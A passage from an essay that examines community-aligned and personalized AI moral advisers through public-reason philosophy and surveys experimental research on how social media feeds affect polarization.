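He would also have had no say in it. CuMA derives a group's norms from survey answers, whereas Leibo and colleagues want the group to set them. Modular Pluralism, an earlier design that *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes, comes closer to letting the group do so. It connects a general model to several small ones, each representing a community or outlook. A diocese or a trade union could in principle train and correct its own small model.

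### One version for the group or one for each person

Suppose a parish adopts a chatbot that follows Catholic teaching on the end of life. It tells a woman that she may refuse a ventilator for her father, and her brother, who belongs to the same parish, thinks this is wrong. They are disagreeing about the same answer, and they can take it to the priest or whoever maintains the model. If each had used a chatbot aligned to their own values, each might have received an answer they liked and had no reason to question it.

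LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that alignment depends on institutions through which affected communities can contest decisions about a system. A parish already has meetings and officers that could serve this purpose, whereas someone with a private model has only a settings page.

Members of the parish may end up debating the question only among themselves. The chatbot may never explain why a secular neighbor would go further than refusing treatment, and when members repeat its answers to one another, they create the false corroboration that Nguyen described. Dissenters inside the group are as badly off as a minority under a national default.

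Overlapping memberships could reduce the danger. A Catholic nurse might use one assistant from her parish, another from her hospital and a third from her union, and meet three sets of norms. A private assistant that she used everywhere could make the differences less noticeable. Community-level alignment should therefore do least harm to moral exchange where people belong to groups that cut across one another, and most where the same people share a church, school, workplace and party.

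Groups can also lose a common vocabulary. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how models that fix the meaning of a loose term can lead groups to use the same word in different senses, or can break up a coalition that depended on the looseness. For example, both sides of the debate on assisted dying appeal to "dignity". If one community's model defines it as control over one's own death and another's defines it as a worth that illness cannot reduce, their members may argue about dignity without noticing that they mean different things by it.

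### What people under one law owe each other

Communities can't each have their own norms about a law that binds them all. The American philosopher John Rawls thought that citizens bound by the same law must justify it to one another. Like Leibo and colleagues, Rawls (1997) begins *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* by observing that free institutions normally produce moral and religious doctrines that no argument will reconcile. He concludes that anyone who proposes terms of cooperation must believe that other citizens could reasonably agree to them as equals, without being dominated or manipulated. He calls this the criterion of reciprocity. A reason doesn't meet this criterion just because others can understand it, since, as Rawls remarks, Michael Servetus could understand why John Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake.

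The duty covers only constitutional questions and matters of basic justice. It applies mainly to judges, officials and candidates, and other citizens should hold them to it. Churches, universities and the media are free to reason as they like, so Rawls could not object to a parish chatbot that argues from scripture. Believers may also use scripture in political arguments, provided they add public reasons in due course.

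The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, denies that a person can test a moral norm by asking privately whether everyone could will it. People must instead deliberate together, each taking up the perspective of all the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, he may also require everyone to agree for identical reasons, whereas Rawls lets people rely on different reasons as long as all of them count as valid. Asking a chatbot to imagine the other side's view would not replace hearing from the other side by Habermas's standard.

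Rawls would also distrust some of the arrangements that Leibo and colleagues accept for holding communities together. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century tolerated each other only as a truce, and either side would have imposed its faith if it had won. Rawls calls such an arrangement a modus vivendi, and thinks it lacks "stability for the right reasons". Leibo and colleagues are content for people to comply out of fear, self-interest or habit, so much of what they propose is a modus vivendi. But a truce is sometimes the best option available. A society still has to live with people who reject constitutional democracy, whom Rawls does not try to persuade.

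### A hospice that refuses assisted dying

Suppose a parliament has legalized assisted dying for the terminally ill and must now decide whether hospices that take public money have to allow it on their premises. A Catholic hospice refuses. One of its patients wants an assisted death and is too ill to travel to another hospice. Catholics and secular campaigners each have a chatbot that follows their group's norms.

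Convention can help a good deal here, even without agreement on the sanctity of life. Parliament can exempt religious hospices but require them to arrange transfers, and courts can hear complaints. Leibo and colleagues discuss a similar clash, over a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and think a robust society must often manage such claims instead of simply rejecting them. But the hospice must still either allow this patient an assisted death or refuse it, so somebody will have to live with a rule they reject and will want a reason for it.

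The Catholic chatbot may answer that life is a gift from God, and the secular one that a person has the right to end her own life. Each answer may satisfy the people who asked for it, but it gives the other side no reason to accept the outcome. The hospice can give a better reason by appealing to freedom of conscience, and the patient by appealing to equal access to a lawful service that her taxes help fund, because both sides can accept these as political values. They can also check the facts, such as how many patients are too ill to transfer.

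These reasons may still leave the two sides deadlocked. Rawls expects this on questions such as abortion, where he wants citizens to vote for the ordering of political values they find most reasonable. The losers can keep arguing but should not resist by force. Public reason and the quilt could therefore lead to the same vote and the same exemption, but under public reason the losing side would have heard a case addressed to it.

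Coexistence by convention can meet Rawls's demand if the conventions include giving such reasons. Leibo and colleagues allow for this, since they praise legislatures in which opponents debate by common rules and suggest that safe AI may have to translate between different ways of reasoning. But none of their four principles requires a community's model to prepare its members to argue with outsiders, and a community that sets its own norms might well leave this out.

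Some philosophers defend a less demanding standard, the "convergence" view, on which a law is justified if everyone has sufficient reason to accept it, even if they share none of those reasons. A Catholic might support the exemption because she believes killing is a sin, and a libertarian because he believes owners may run a hospice as they like. *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason* defends this view partly by arguing that a demand for shared reasons discriminates against many communities of faith. The convergence view is probably the best philosophical defense of letting each community set its own norms, and community models would make it easy to practice, since each could explain the same bill in its users' own terms.

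According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual objection to convergence is that it gives citizens no assurance that others are committed to reasoning with them. Tailored explanations would add to this worry. Rawls lets people argue from a doctrine they don't hold, to show its believers that it supports a fair arrangement, but only if they openly say they are doing this. The patient and a Catholic nurse might each read a custom-made case for the exemption without knowing whether anyone had offered it sincerely.

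### The groups that do the arguing

*AI and Democratic Publics*, Farrell and Han's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to disinterested individuals exchanging reasons. People mostly form their political views in families, congregations, parties and movements, and democracy depends on lasting groups that expect to bargain with one another again. Farrell and Han follow the philosopher John Dewey in calling such a group a public. Its members recognize a common problem and act on it together, which changes their understanding of what they want.

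One of Farrell and Han's examples is a dispute in which separate norms were impossible, because the United States needed one algorithm to decide which patients would get donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, then had to share it with patients and donor families who had other ideas of fairness. It took them a decade to reach a compromise that most could accept. Farrell and Han think the groups developed some common purpose because they had to keep dealing with one another.

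They also describe ISAIAH, a multi-faith coalition in Minnesota whose members include Muslim centers, churches, rural groups and child-care providers. When the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, progressive Christians in the coalition were furious, while the Muslim groups and some others supported the decision. The leaders negotiated and stayed together, and in 2023 they helped pass a large package of social legislation, even though their side had a majority of one in the state senate. ISAIAH's organizers had been meeting for four hours every other Monday.

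The member groups kept their own norms, as Leibo and colleagues would want, but they also had to deal with one another regularly. If each group had asked its own chatbot how to respond to the ruling, the chatbot might have advised it to leave, and that advice might have been faithful to the group's values. Farrell and Han chose ISAIAH as a success story, and they acknowledge that strong civic groups can do great harm, as some did in Germany before the Nazis took power.

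In Farrell and Han's account, technology matters because it affects how the members of a public see themselves and one another. Coffee houses and opinion surveys once did this, and AI increasingly does. Campaigns already use AI to send different appeals to small groups of voters. Farrell and Han suspect that this may win elections, but that the resulting coalitions have no ties among their members and break when an issue divides them. Community models could have a similar effect if they replaced the meetings where groups bargain.

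Farrell and Han do not test this, and they think AI might also strengthen publics. They suggest that a model with a visible bias toward one perspective might be more useful for solving problems than one that looks for common ground. A parish's chatbot could have that advantage, since both its users and their opponents would know whose norms it followed. With a private model, even the user may not know what it has inferred about their values.

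## Personal moral advisers and the philosophers' dispute over them

Philosophers began designing moral advisers for individuals several years before ChatGPT appeared. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed software that would tell people what their own principles require, to make them better by their own standards. This aim is more ambitious than giving people answers they like, and it better justifies fitting moral advice to one person.

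### Advice from declared principles

People often fall short of principles they sincerely hold. Giubilini and Savulescu blame this on missing information, biased judgment and weak will. Someone who cares about the environment may put a cup in the wrong bin because she does not know what it is made of. A shopper who cares about animals may choose eggs by the picture on the box.

The Artificial Moral Advisor would ask its user for moral criteria, or work them out from answers to questions about particular situations. It would then gather the relevant facts and rank the options by how well they met the criteria. For a strict utilitarian, who judges actions only by how much good they do overall, it would calculate expected benefits. For a user who just wanted to be a good Catholic, it could apply principles that a Catholic expert had entered.

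The design adapts an idea from the philosopher Roderick Firth, who analyzed moral statements as claims about how an "ideal observer" would react. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can keep them all in mind at once, and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. It also gives everyone the same verdict, whereas the Artificial Moral Advisor's verdicts about what a user ought to do are conditional on that user's principles. A Catholic and a utilitarian who asked about assisted dying could therefore get opposite advice without contradiction. They would still disagree about assisted dying, but neither would have received a reason to think the other was wrong.

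Giubilini and Savulescu, who are not relativists, make the advice conditional out of respect for users' autonomy. They would have moral experts add filters to prevent the adviser from recommending, for example, killing or stealing. They also expect surprising advice to change people's principles. Suppose the adviser tells a self-declared utilitarian that she ought to give half her income to charity. She might decide to give a third, or conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding and keep only a duty to help others when it requires little sacrifice. These adjustments aim at reflective equilibrium, in which a person's principles and her judgments about particular cases fit together. In the narrow version she works within one moral outlook, and in the wide version she also weighs rival outlooks.

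### Advice from a person's record

Savulescu and Giubilini later criticized their own design. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), they and their colleagues argue that it relies too much on what users declare, because people often do not know their values until they have made a choice, and experience keeps changing those values. They therefore propose iSAGE, a language model that would learn a person's values from their writings, conversations and social media posts, and perhaps from records of their behavior. A typical answer would tell the user that someone with their past choices puts one value above another, and would therefore probably choose a certain option now. It would also include reasons and a degree of confidence.

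Giubilini and colleagues imagine a user called Alex, who cares deeply about her family, phones her parents every week and visits them every holiday. She takes a job with long hours and frequent travel. iSAGE detects from her calendar and email that the gaps between her visits are growing, and suggests video calls before her next trips. It also tells her that over the past year career and success have become more important to her relative to family and loyalty. Alex can then decide whether she wants to become that sort of person. They call this a "moral mirror".

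The system is hypothetical. In support of it, Giubilini and colleagues cite research in which language models judged people's preferences from descriptions of them with over 80 percent accuracy when the models were confident, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested such abilities for moral guidance. Moral guidance is harder because the same behavior can express different values. Alex may have missed visits because she now cares more about success, or because she is afraid of losing a job that supports her parents, and her calendar would look the same in either case. Giubilini and colleagues also worry that accurate feedback could do harm. For instance, an environmentalist might learn how far her conduct fell short and give up on the cause.

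### A vegetarian changes her mind at dinner

An adviser that tracks changing values has to decide which changes to accept. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the anchoring problem. The adviser he describes keeps two models of its user, one of who they are and one of who they want to become, and tries to bring the first closer to the second. When the user disowns the values in those models, the adviser can either "drop anchor" and hold the user to their original values, or "chase the horizon" and adjust to the user's current values and aspirations.

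In Lang's example, a lapsed vegetarian, here called Nora, wants to give up meat again. Her host at a homestay offers her a meat dish, and she asks her adviser whether to eat it. The adviser reminds her of her aspiration and suggests that she politely decline. Nora replies that she no longer thinks eating animals is wrong.

An anchored adviser would keep recommending that Nora decline. If she is just hungry, or embarrassed to refuse, this is the help she wanted when she set the adviser up. But if she has changed her mind after months of thought, the adviser is holding her to her old opinion.

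An adviser that keeps updating to match Nora's current values would revise its models and tell her to enjoy the meal. This would respect a real change of mind. But if she woke up ashamed and declared herself a vegetarian again, the adviser would agree with her at breakfast and again when she changed her mind at the next dinner, so it could never help her keep a commitment she found hard.

Lang sees three possible explanations for what Nora says: the adviser misunderstood her values from the start, she has changed them, or she is making an excuse. If she is sincere and knows herself well, she will usually say that she "never" held the value if the adviser misunderstood her, and that she "no longer" holds it if she has changed. An excuse is harder to identify because it can sound the same as a sincere answer. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgment akrasia, and Lang worries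 that someone who does this may deny the judgment to excuse the act.

To tell the cases apart, he borrows a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard. A traveler with one free day may have to choose between a hike and a concert, but she can value both without tension. Nora, by contrast, thinks as a vegetarian that the taste of meat should count for nothing, yet part of her is moved by it. Her two outlooks cannot both be right about what matters, so weighing them against each other does not help. Lang thinks the adviser should side by default with the outlook she has endorsed on reflection, but stay open to the possibility that the other is the start of a better one.

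His reason for this openness is the case of Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing it is wrong. Huck's considered judgment favors returning Jim to his owner, so an anchored adviser would have told him to do that.

### Co-reasoning

Lang's remedy, which he calls co-reasoning, is for the adviser and the user to work out together what has changed. The adviser contributes its memory and its ability to find patterns, and the user contributes introspection and knowledge of her own life, which the adviser mostly learns about from her. Both must give reasons. The adviser may not overrule the user, but it may refuse to revise its models until she explains herself, and it asks for more explanation if the change is sudden, large and poorly motivated.

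With Nora, the adviser might begin by asking whether she ever believed that eating meat was wrong, and what she felt when it suggested declining. If she has eaten meat four times this year, always as a guest, and wrote each time that she regretted it, the adviser could then ask how this dinner differs. If she admits that she feels she is betraying herself, that is some evidence that she is making an excuse, and the adviser can help her find a gracious way to refuse. If her old conviction now seems foreign to her, a real change is more likely. The two might conclude that she objects to factory farming but not to a meal from a neighbor's goat. If the evidence is unclear, the adviser leaves its models unchanged and waits.

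Co-reasoning is better than either fixed setting, but feelings are a doubtful guide. People who leave a strict religion can feel guilty for years about things they no longer consider wrong, and an adviser that treated their guilt as evidence of akrasia would keep steering them back toward the values they had rejected. Lang counts such feelings as evidence but allows other considerations to override them. He again has Huck in mind, since Huck feels guilty about the best thing he does.

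Co-reasoning also covers less than it may seem to. Lang specifies that Nora need only justify the claim that her values have changed, not the new values themselves. The adviser tests whether the change is genuine, and it would ask much the same questions of a meat-eater who was turning vegetarian. Nora may end up defending her new view along the way, but the adviser has no standard of its own for judging that defense inadequate.

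### Who has to decide

Some critics object that nobody can hand over the decisions that such advisers are meant to help with. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, begins by contrasting facts with values. Facts about geography are consistent with one another, so someone who knows that Paris is west of Prague can infer that Prague is east of Paris, and when two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is mistaken. But values such as liberty and equality can conflict without either being a mistake, and a person who chooses one may rightly regret the loss of the other. If values do not form a consistent system, a model cannot fill gaps in its knowledge of them by inference, as it could with geography.

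Someone therefore has to judge which value matters more in each case. Queloz argues that this judgment belongs to the person who will act, even if a model has learned exactly which considerations she finds relevant. A student choosing between philosophy and consulting could have a perfect list of the reasons on each side and still have to ask what she should do. In answering, she may discover what is important to her, or decide it for the first time.

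Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, turned this argument against personalization. Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, calls her conclusion counterintuitive: because moral deliberation is personal, developers should build generalist advisers instead of personalized ones. One reason to agree with her is that users can mistake advice that already incorporates their values for their own conclusions, and so may not ask whether it suits them. They still have to ask this about general advice, which obviously comes from outside. Queloz accepts the case against personalized advisers but thinks conflicts among values limit generalist ones too.

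The objection applies most clearly to iSAGE, which would tell users what someone with their record would probably do. Queloz, as quoted by Lang, complains that a personalized model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". Lang answers that this defeats only advisers that dictate, and that co-reasoning leaves the decision to the user. He is right in principle, but his answer holds in practice only if tired or anxious people don't treat a well-informed suggestion as a decision, and there is little evidence about that. *Limitations of Computational Morality* reports that empirical studies of moral advisers remain scarce, although some have found that AI systems can subtly influence people's moral judgments.

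Lang also argues against generic advisers. He says people have little reason to choose a utilitarian adviser unless they already lean toward utilitarianism, and that such an adviser would treat every doubt as something to argue away. He adds that if advisers with rival doctrines are going to compete anyway, even a believer in one doctrine should prefer personalized advisers, since misguided users could at least drift in the right direction with them. But he is thinking of advisers built to promote a single doctrine. His arguments have much less force against a generalist adviser that presents several moral views to everyone who asks, as in Overton pluralism.

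### Private advice and public problems

In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), a commentary on Lang, Queloz turns to the political risks of personal advisers, drawing on the political philosopher Judith Shklar's "liberalism of fear", which puts preventing the worst evils ahead of achieving the greatest good. Queloz fears that powerful people could use the advisers to manipulate users, and that the advisers could help injustice persist by presenting it as a matter of individual self-improvement.

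Alex's story illustrates the second fear, although Giubilini and colleagues did not write it for that purpose. Her employer's demands keep her from her parents, and iSAGE suggests video calls. It does not suggest that she and her colleagues ask for shorter hours. If thousands of employees got similar advice, each might cope a little better without learning that the others had the same problem. Giubilini and colleagues list a related objection, that their system could make moral improvement the individual's responsibility and draw attention away from structural change.

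In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) replies that it depends on the user. Someone who aspires to inner detachment may treat oppression as a psychological obstacle, while someone with political aspirations could use co-reasoning to understand politics better. To prevent manipulation, he would let the adviser take in information only from its user, though he concedes that it would be hard to check whether a company has complied.

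The two also disagree about how equal the conversation would be. Queloz points out that an adviser could answer Nora's change of heart by citing 132 earlier occasions when she felt differently, and that she might find this hard to resist. Lang thinks she should find it hard to resist, just as she would if 30 friends and relatives remembered the same thing. The comparison is fair for evidence about Nora's past. But her friends would probably disagree among themselves about eating meat, and some would tell her that her old view was mistaken.

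Queloz proposes three political constraints. The first, which Lang accepts, is that preventing domination should take priority over helping people reach their aspirations. The second is that the public should be able to contest the norms advisers operate by, and the third is that some civic burdens should not be personalized.

Lang also accepts public contest, though he has reservations about how much democratic control Queloz wants. His own design shows why public contest is needed. An adviser cannot let each user choose the rules for deciding when a change of values is genuine, because a user who revised those rules would undermine the authority that had approved the revision. These rules are therefore shared default values, even in a fully personalized product. One of them requires extra justification for sudden changes. Lang allows that a transformative experience can meet this requirement,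 but if millions of people had to satisfy it, conversions of every kind might become a little harder. He suggests that developers disclose such commitments, for instance by advertising an adviser as "Callardian". Users would then know which theory they were getting, but disclosure would not give the public a way to change it.

Lang rejects the constraint on civic burdens because an adviser that pushed a civic outlook on its user would no longer be personalized. A juror has a civic duty to hear both sides, whatever kind of person she hopes to become, and Rawls's duty to offer reasons that other citizens could accept is similar. Lang's kind of adviser would encourage such duties only in people whose values already included them.

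### Mill's demand for real opponents

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people who know only their own side of a question do not understand even that side. He thought they must hear the opposing arguments from people who believe them and will defend them as well as they can, not just from their own teachers, who present the arguments along with refutations. Otherwise they never feel the full force of the objections, and even a true opinion becomes a dogma whose grounds its holders have forgotten.

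Personal advisers can tell Nora that her conduct does not match her values, or that two of her values conflict. Lang's adviser would tell her what she would advise herself if she were more like the person she wants to be, but never that something is right or wrong as such. Her host, by contrast, may think that refusing food from someone's own animals is an insult, and can tell her that the person she wants to be has bad priorities.

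Criticizing people by their own standards can still accomplish a great deal. Frederick Douglass condemned American slavery in 1852 by appealing to the Declaration of Independence, which his listeners professed to revere. But Douglass had been enslaved and was arguing in earnest, so he was also the kind of opponent Mill wanted. Huck Finn is a harder case for personal advisers. His principles supported slavery, but his friendship with Jim changed his conduct.

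A person with bad but consistent values presents the same difficulty. Lang considers a sincere eugenicist who favors forced sterilization, and suggests that developers could exclude values far outside current moral debate. He prefers to answer that self-scrutiny tends to weaken bad values, and that people give up a value more decisively after living by it and being disappointed. That may be true of vanity, where the person disappointed is the one who holds the value. But a eugenicist's policy harms other people, so he could live by it contentedly for decades.

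The defenders' best reply relies on a distinction that Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) draw in *Rage against the authority machines* between deferring to a speaker and being inspired by one. In their example, two colleagues have a running joke of telling each other that the statistics in their latest papers are wrong. One day the joke prompts one of them, a biologist, to think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. Her colleague did not believe what he said, but she learned from it because she checked for herself. An adviser could likewise give Nora an argument that it does not believe, and she could judge the argument on its merits. Mill himself allowed for something like this when he wrote that if an important truth has no living opponents, people should imagine some and give them the best arguments a skillful devil's advocate could find.

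Such arguments need not be caricatures. Giubilini and colleagues would let users consult models of philosophers they admire, such as Peter Singer or Michael Sandel. Lang cites an experiment in which readers of Daniel Dennett, including scholars, could not reliably tell his answers from those of a model trained on his works. Most people rarely seek out a capable opponent, so a good imitation might argue the other side better than anyone they would otherwise hear. Researchers have since tested chatbots that voice disagreement.

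This answers much of Mill's worry about weak versions of the other side's arguments. But it requires the adviser to do more than correct its user by the user's own standards. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that, since they imagine an adviser that suggests other moral values and perhaps acts as a persuader. Lang's adviser could do this only for a user who wanted to hear other views, and people tend to consult thinkers they already admire.

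Even if an adviser imitates an opponent very well, the real opponent is absent from the conversation. *AI Moral Enhancement* criticizes such proposals for overlooking how people already improve one another morally by arguing with each other. If Nora debates eating meat with her adviser instead of her host, he doesn't learn why she hesitated, and she can't find out whether her reasons would have persuaded him.

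Lang expects many advisers to send their users back to other people. An adviser would hardly tell a man who wants to be a better father, for example, to spend less time with his family or to ignore what they think of him. Nora's adviser might suggest that she ask her host about his animals. But Lang concedes that someone who aspires to complete self-reliance may become more insular, and he attributes this to the aspiration, not the adviser. On that view, the adviser would be working as intended even if its user stopped listening to anyone else.

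## The precedent of social media feeds

Long before chatbots existed, people worried that personalization would cut citizens off from one another. The worry was first about newspapers and later about social media, where researchers could test it on real users.

### The Daily Me and the filter bubble

In 1995 the technologist Nicholas Negroponte predicted the "Daily Me", a newspaper whose readers would choose all its contents in advance. In *Republic.com*, Sunstein (2001) imagined people who read only opinion pieces they agreed with, and asked whether this would be good for democracy.

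In a discussion of the book in the *New York Review of Books* (Sunstein and Fallows, 2002), Sunstein called the Daily Me a thought experiment, which he used to identify two requirements of free expression: encounters that people neither choose nor expect, and experiences that many of them share. He thought many people were using the internet to narrow their horizons, but did not suggest that most were. He wrote in a University of Chicago Law School essay, *Sunstein on the Internet and Political Polarization*, that the prediction was coming true for many people.

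Readers of the Daily Me choose their own news, but the activist Eli Pariser worried about software that chooses for them. He told The Marginalian (2011) that a filter bubble is the personal universe of information someone lives in online. In *The Filter Bubble*, Pariser (2011) described it as unique, invisible and passive. He explains in Outlook Business' *Cause for Concern* that a cable channel about golf has other viewers, but each person is alone in a filter bubble. Most viewers of a conservative channel also know it is conservative, whereas people in a filter bubble cannot see how the software selected their news.

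People who cite these predictions often treat three claims as one: that users mostly see content from people like themselves, that this changes their opinions, and that it makes them dislike their opponents. Any of the three could be true without the others.

### How much agreement people see

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) examined what all active adult users in the United States saw on Facebook in the summer of 2020. A Facebook model estimated each user's politics from left to right, and the researchers scored pages and groups by their audiences. The median user received 50.4 percent of their content from like-minded friends, pages and groups, 14.7 percent from sources on the other side, and the rest from sources near the middle.

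Few people saw content almost entirely from their own side. About a fifth of users received more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources, and slightly more than a fifth received less than a quarter. Political content made up only 6.9 percent of what the median user saw, so most posts from like-minded friends were not political.

Nyhan and colleagues call the extreme cases echo chambers, but in Nguyen's terms they studied epistemic bubbles, because they measured what people saw and not whom they trusted. They also classified sources rather than posts. *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media* (Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues, 2026) examines individual articles. A newspaper with readers on both sides may print articles that please each of them. If a feed gave every reader the congenial ones, data on which newspapers people read would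 not show that their articles differed.

The algorithmic feed on X, formerly Twitter, showed Democrats a slightly larger share of conservative political posts than the chronological feed did, which Pariser had not predicted. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the two feeds, the chronological one showing the newest posts from accounts the user follows. Among political posts shown to Democrats, 9.3 percent were conservative in the algorithmic feed and 5.4 percent in the chronological one. The share rose because the algorithm favored conservative posts for everyone, although it also favored activists on each user's own side.

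### Software and users' own choices

Like-minded feeds could come from the software or from users' decisions about whom to follow. Levy (2020), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, found evidence of both. In early 2018 he surveyed 37,494 American Facebook users and randomly divided them into three groups. He offered one group subscriptions to up to four liberal news outlets, such as MSNBC, and another up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News. The third group got no offer. About half of each group offered subscriptions accepted at least one.

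A smaller group let Levy record their feeds through a browser extension. People offered outlets from the opposing side saw substantially fewer posts from those outlets than people offered like-minded outlets saw from theirs. This was partly because they subscribed to fewer outlets and used Facebook less, but Facebook's algorithm also showed them fewer posts from the outlets they had subscribed to. The American Economic Association's *The Facebook filter bubble* (2021) contrasts this with cable companies, which don't cut Fox News programs for liberals who watch MSNBC. When opposing news did appear, people were willing to read it, and many visited the outlets' websites.

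*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) used a simulated platform to test whether users' choices alone could produce like-minded clusters. Its 500 users were copies of a language model, GPT-4o-mini, each with a persona based on a real respondent to an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular ones from other accounts.

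Larooij and Törnberg measured clustering with the E–I index, which compares the number of follower ties between parties, $E$, with the number inside them, $I$:

$$\text{E–I} = \frac{E - I}{E + I}$$

The index is 0 when ties within and across parties are equally common and −1 when everyone follows only their own party. It averaged −0.84 over five runs, so about 92 percent of ties were within a party.

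Larooij and Törnberg say these partisan clusters formed without a recommendation algorithm. Their simulation did choose popular posts to show users, which is a simple form of recommendation, although it ignored users' politics. But the clusters were just as strong when the researchers replaced the popular posts with the most recent ones, so users' decisions about whom to follow were enough to separate the parties in the simulation.

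Switching to recent posts was one of six remedies they tried. It spread attention much more evenly, but gave politically extreme users a greater advantage in attracting followers. Showing users more posts from the other party had little effect, because users kept engaging with their own side. Promoting posts that showed empathy and reasoning did the most to reduce clustering, yet about 87 percent of ties stayed within a party, and attention became concentrated on a few high-scoring posts. Demoting popular posts made attention somewhat more equal without reducing clustering. Hiding follower and repost counts, or users' biographies, changed little.

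A simulation like this can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern, and researchers can use it to test changes that a company would never allow. The main pattern also appeared with two other language models. But the simulation cannot show that people behave like the simulated users. Models tend to caricature the groups they imitate, so a model playing a Republican may follow Republicans more consistently than a real Republican would. Larooij and Törnberg measured who followed whom, not whether opinions changed, and they present their results as a starting point for further research.

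*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses simulation more modestly, to compare several remedies before researchers test any on people. Field experiments are expensive, and platforms increasingly restrict researchers' access.

### Effects on opinions

Nyhan and colleagues also ran an experiment on 23,377 Facebook users around the 2020 presidential election. For three months, Facebook ranked content from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of about half of them. The table shows the average share of content each group of users saw from each kind of source.

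| Source | Unchanged feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposing side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

The researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes chosen in advance, including how extreme people's positions were and whether they believed false claims. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person is from the average. People with altered feeds engaged more readily with the like-minded posts they still saw. Employees of Meta, which owns Facebook, worked on the study, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

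This is strong evidence that reducing like-minded content for three months does not moderate people's views, but weaker evidence that such content never hardened them. For ethical reasons, the researchers reduced exposure rather than increase it, and they note that an increase might have had a larger effect. Participants had also used Facebook before the experiment, many for years, though the results did not vary with how long they had been members.

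Hearing more from the other side can even backfire. For *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who often used Twitter and offered some of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month. Each day the account reposted 24 messages from politicians, commentators and organizations on the opposing side.

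Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale of policy views. For the 53 who correctly answered every question about the messages, the estimated shift was 0.60 points. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. Nguyen's account predicts a backlash when people distrust a speaker. Bail and colleagues could not establish the cause, but suggest that Republicans may have reacted to the speakers' prominence or simply to seeing more politics. Levy's participants, who chose whether to subscribe to mainstream outlets, showed no detectable change in political opinions.

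Gauthier and colleagues gave researchers a reason to reconsider the earlier null results. Working independently of X, they randomly assigned American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Some of the 4,965 people who finished had switched the algorithm on for the experiment, and others had switched it off. The table shows, in percentage points, how each of these groups differed from similar users who kept their original feed.

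| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Turning the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right, but turning it off had no statistically significant effects. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts would keep appearing after a switch to the chronological feed, and Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain the difference. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off can therefore miss effects the algorithm has already had. But people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may also have been easier to influence for some reason the researchers did not measure.

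Republicans and independents seem to account for the shift, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. If Democrats didn't shift, the algorithm may have widened the gap between the parties while showing both of them more conservative content. A feed can therefore increase polarization even if it doesn't show each side mainly views it already holds.

### Effects on feelings about opponents

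Levy's experiment slightly changed participants' feelings toward the parties but not their opinions. About two months after the offers, 17,635 participants rated how warmly they felt toward each party, from 0 to 100 degrees. The gap between their ratings of the two parties was 0.58 degrees smaller among people offered opposing outlets than among people offered congenial ones. For those who subscribed because of the offer, the estimated difference was 0.96 degrees. By comparison, the gap among Americans grew by between 4 and 11 degrees from 1996 to 2016. Levy suspects that reading the other side's news helped people understand that side's arguments.

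*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that changed how much hostility American users saw on X in the summer of 2024. A browser extension reordered their feeds, and a language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility or contempt for democracy, such as partisan animosity and support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these signs counted as hostile. The extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants, and for others added about 11 a day that fitted their own political attitudes. The experiment lasted ten days, including three with no changes, and 1,256 people completed it.

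People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the opposing party than a comparison group did, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that affective polarization in the United States took about three years to change by that much. They surveyed people the day after the experiment, so the effect may not have lasted.

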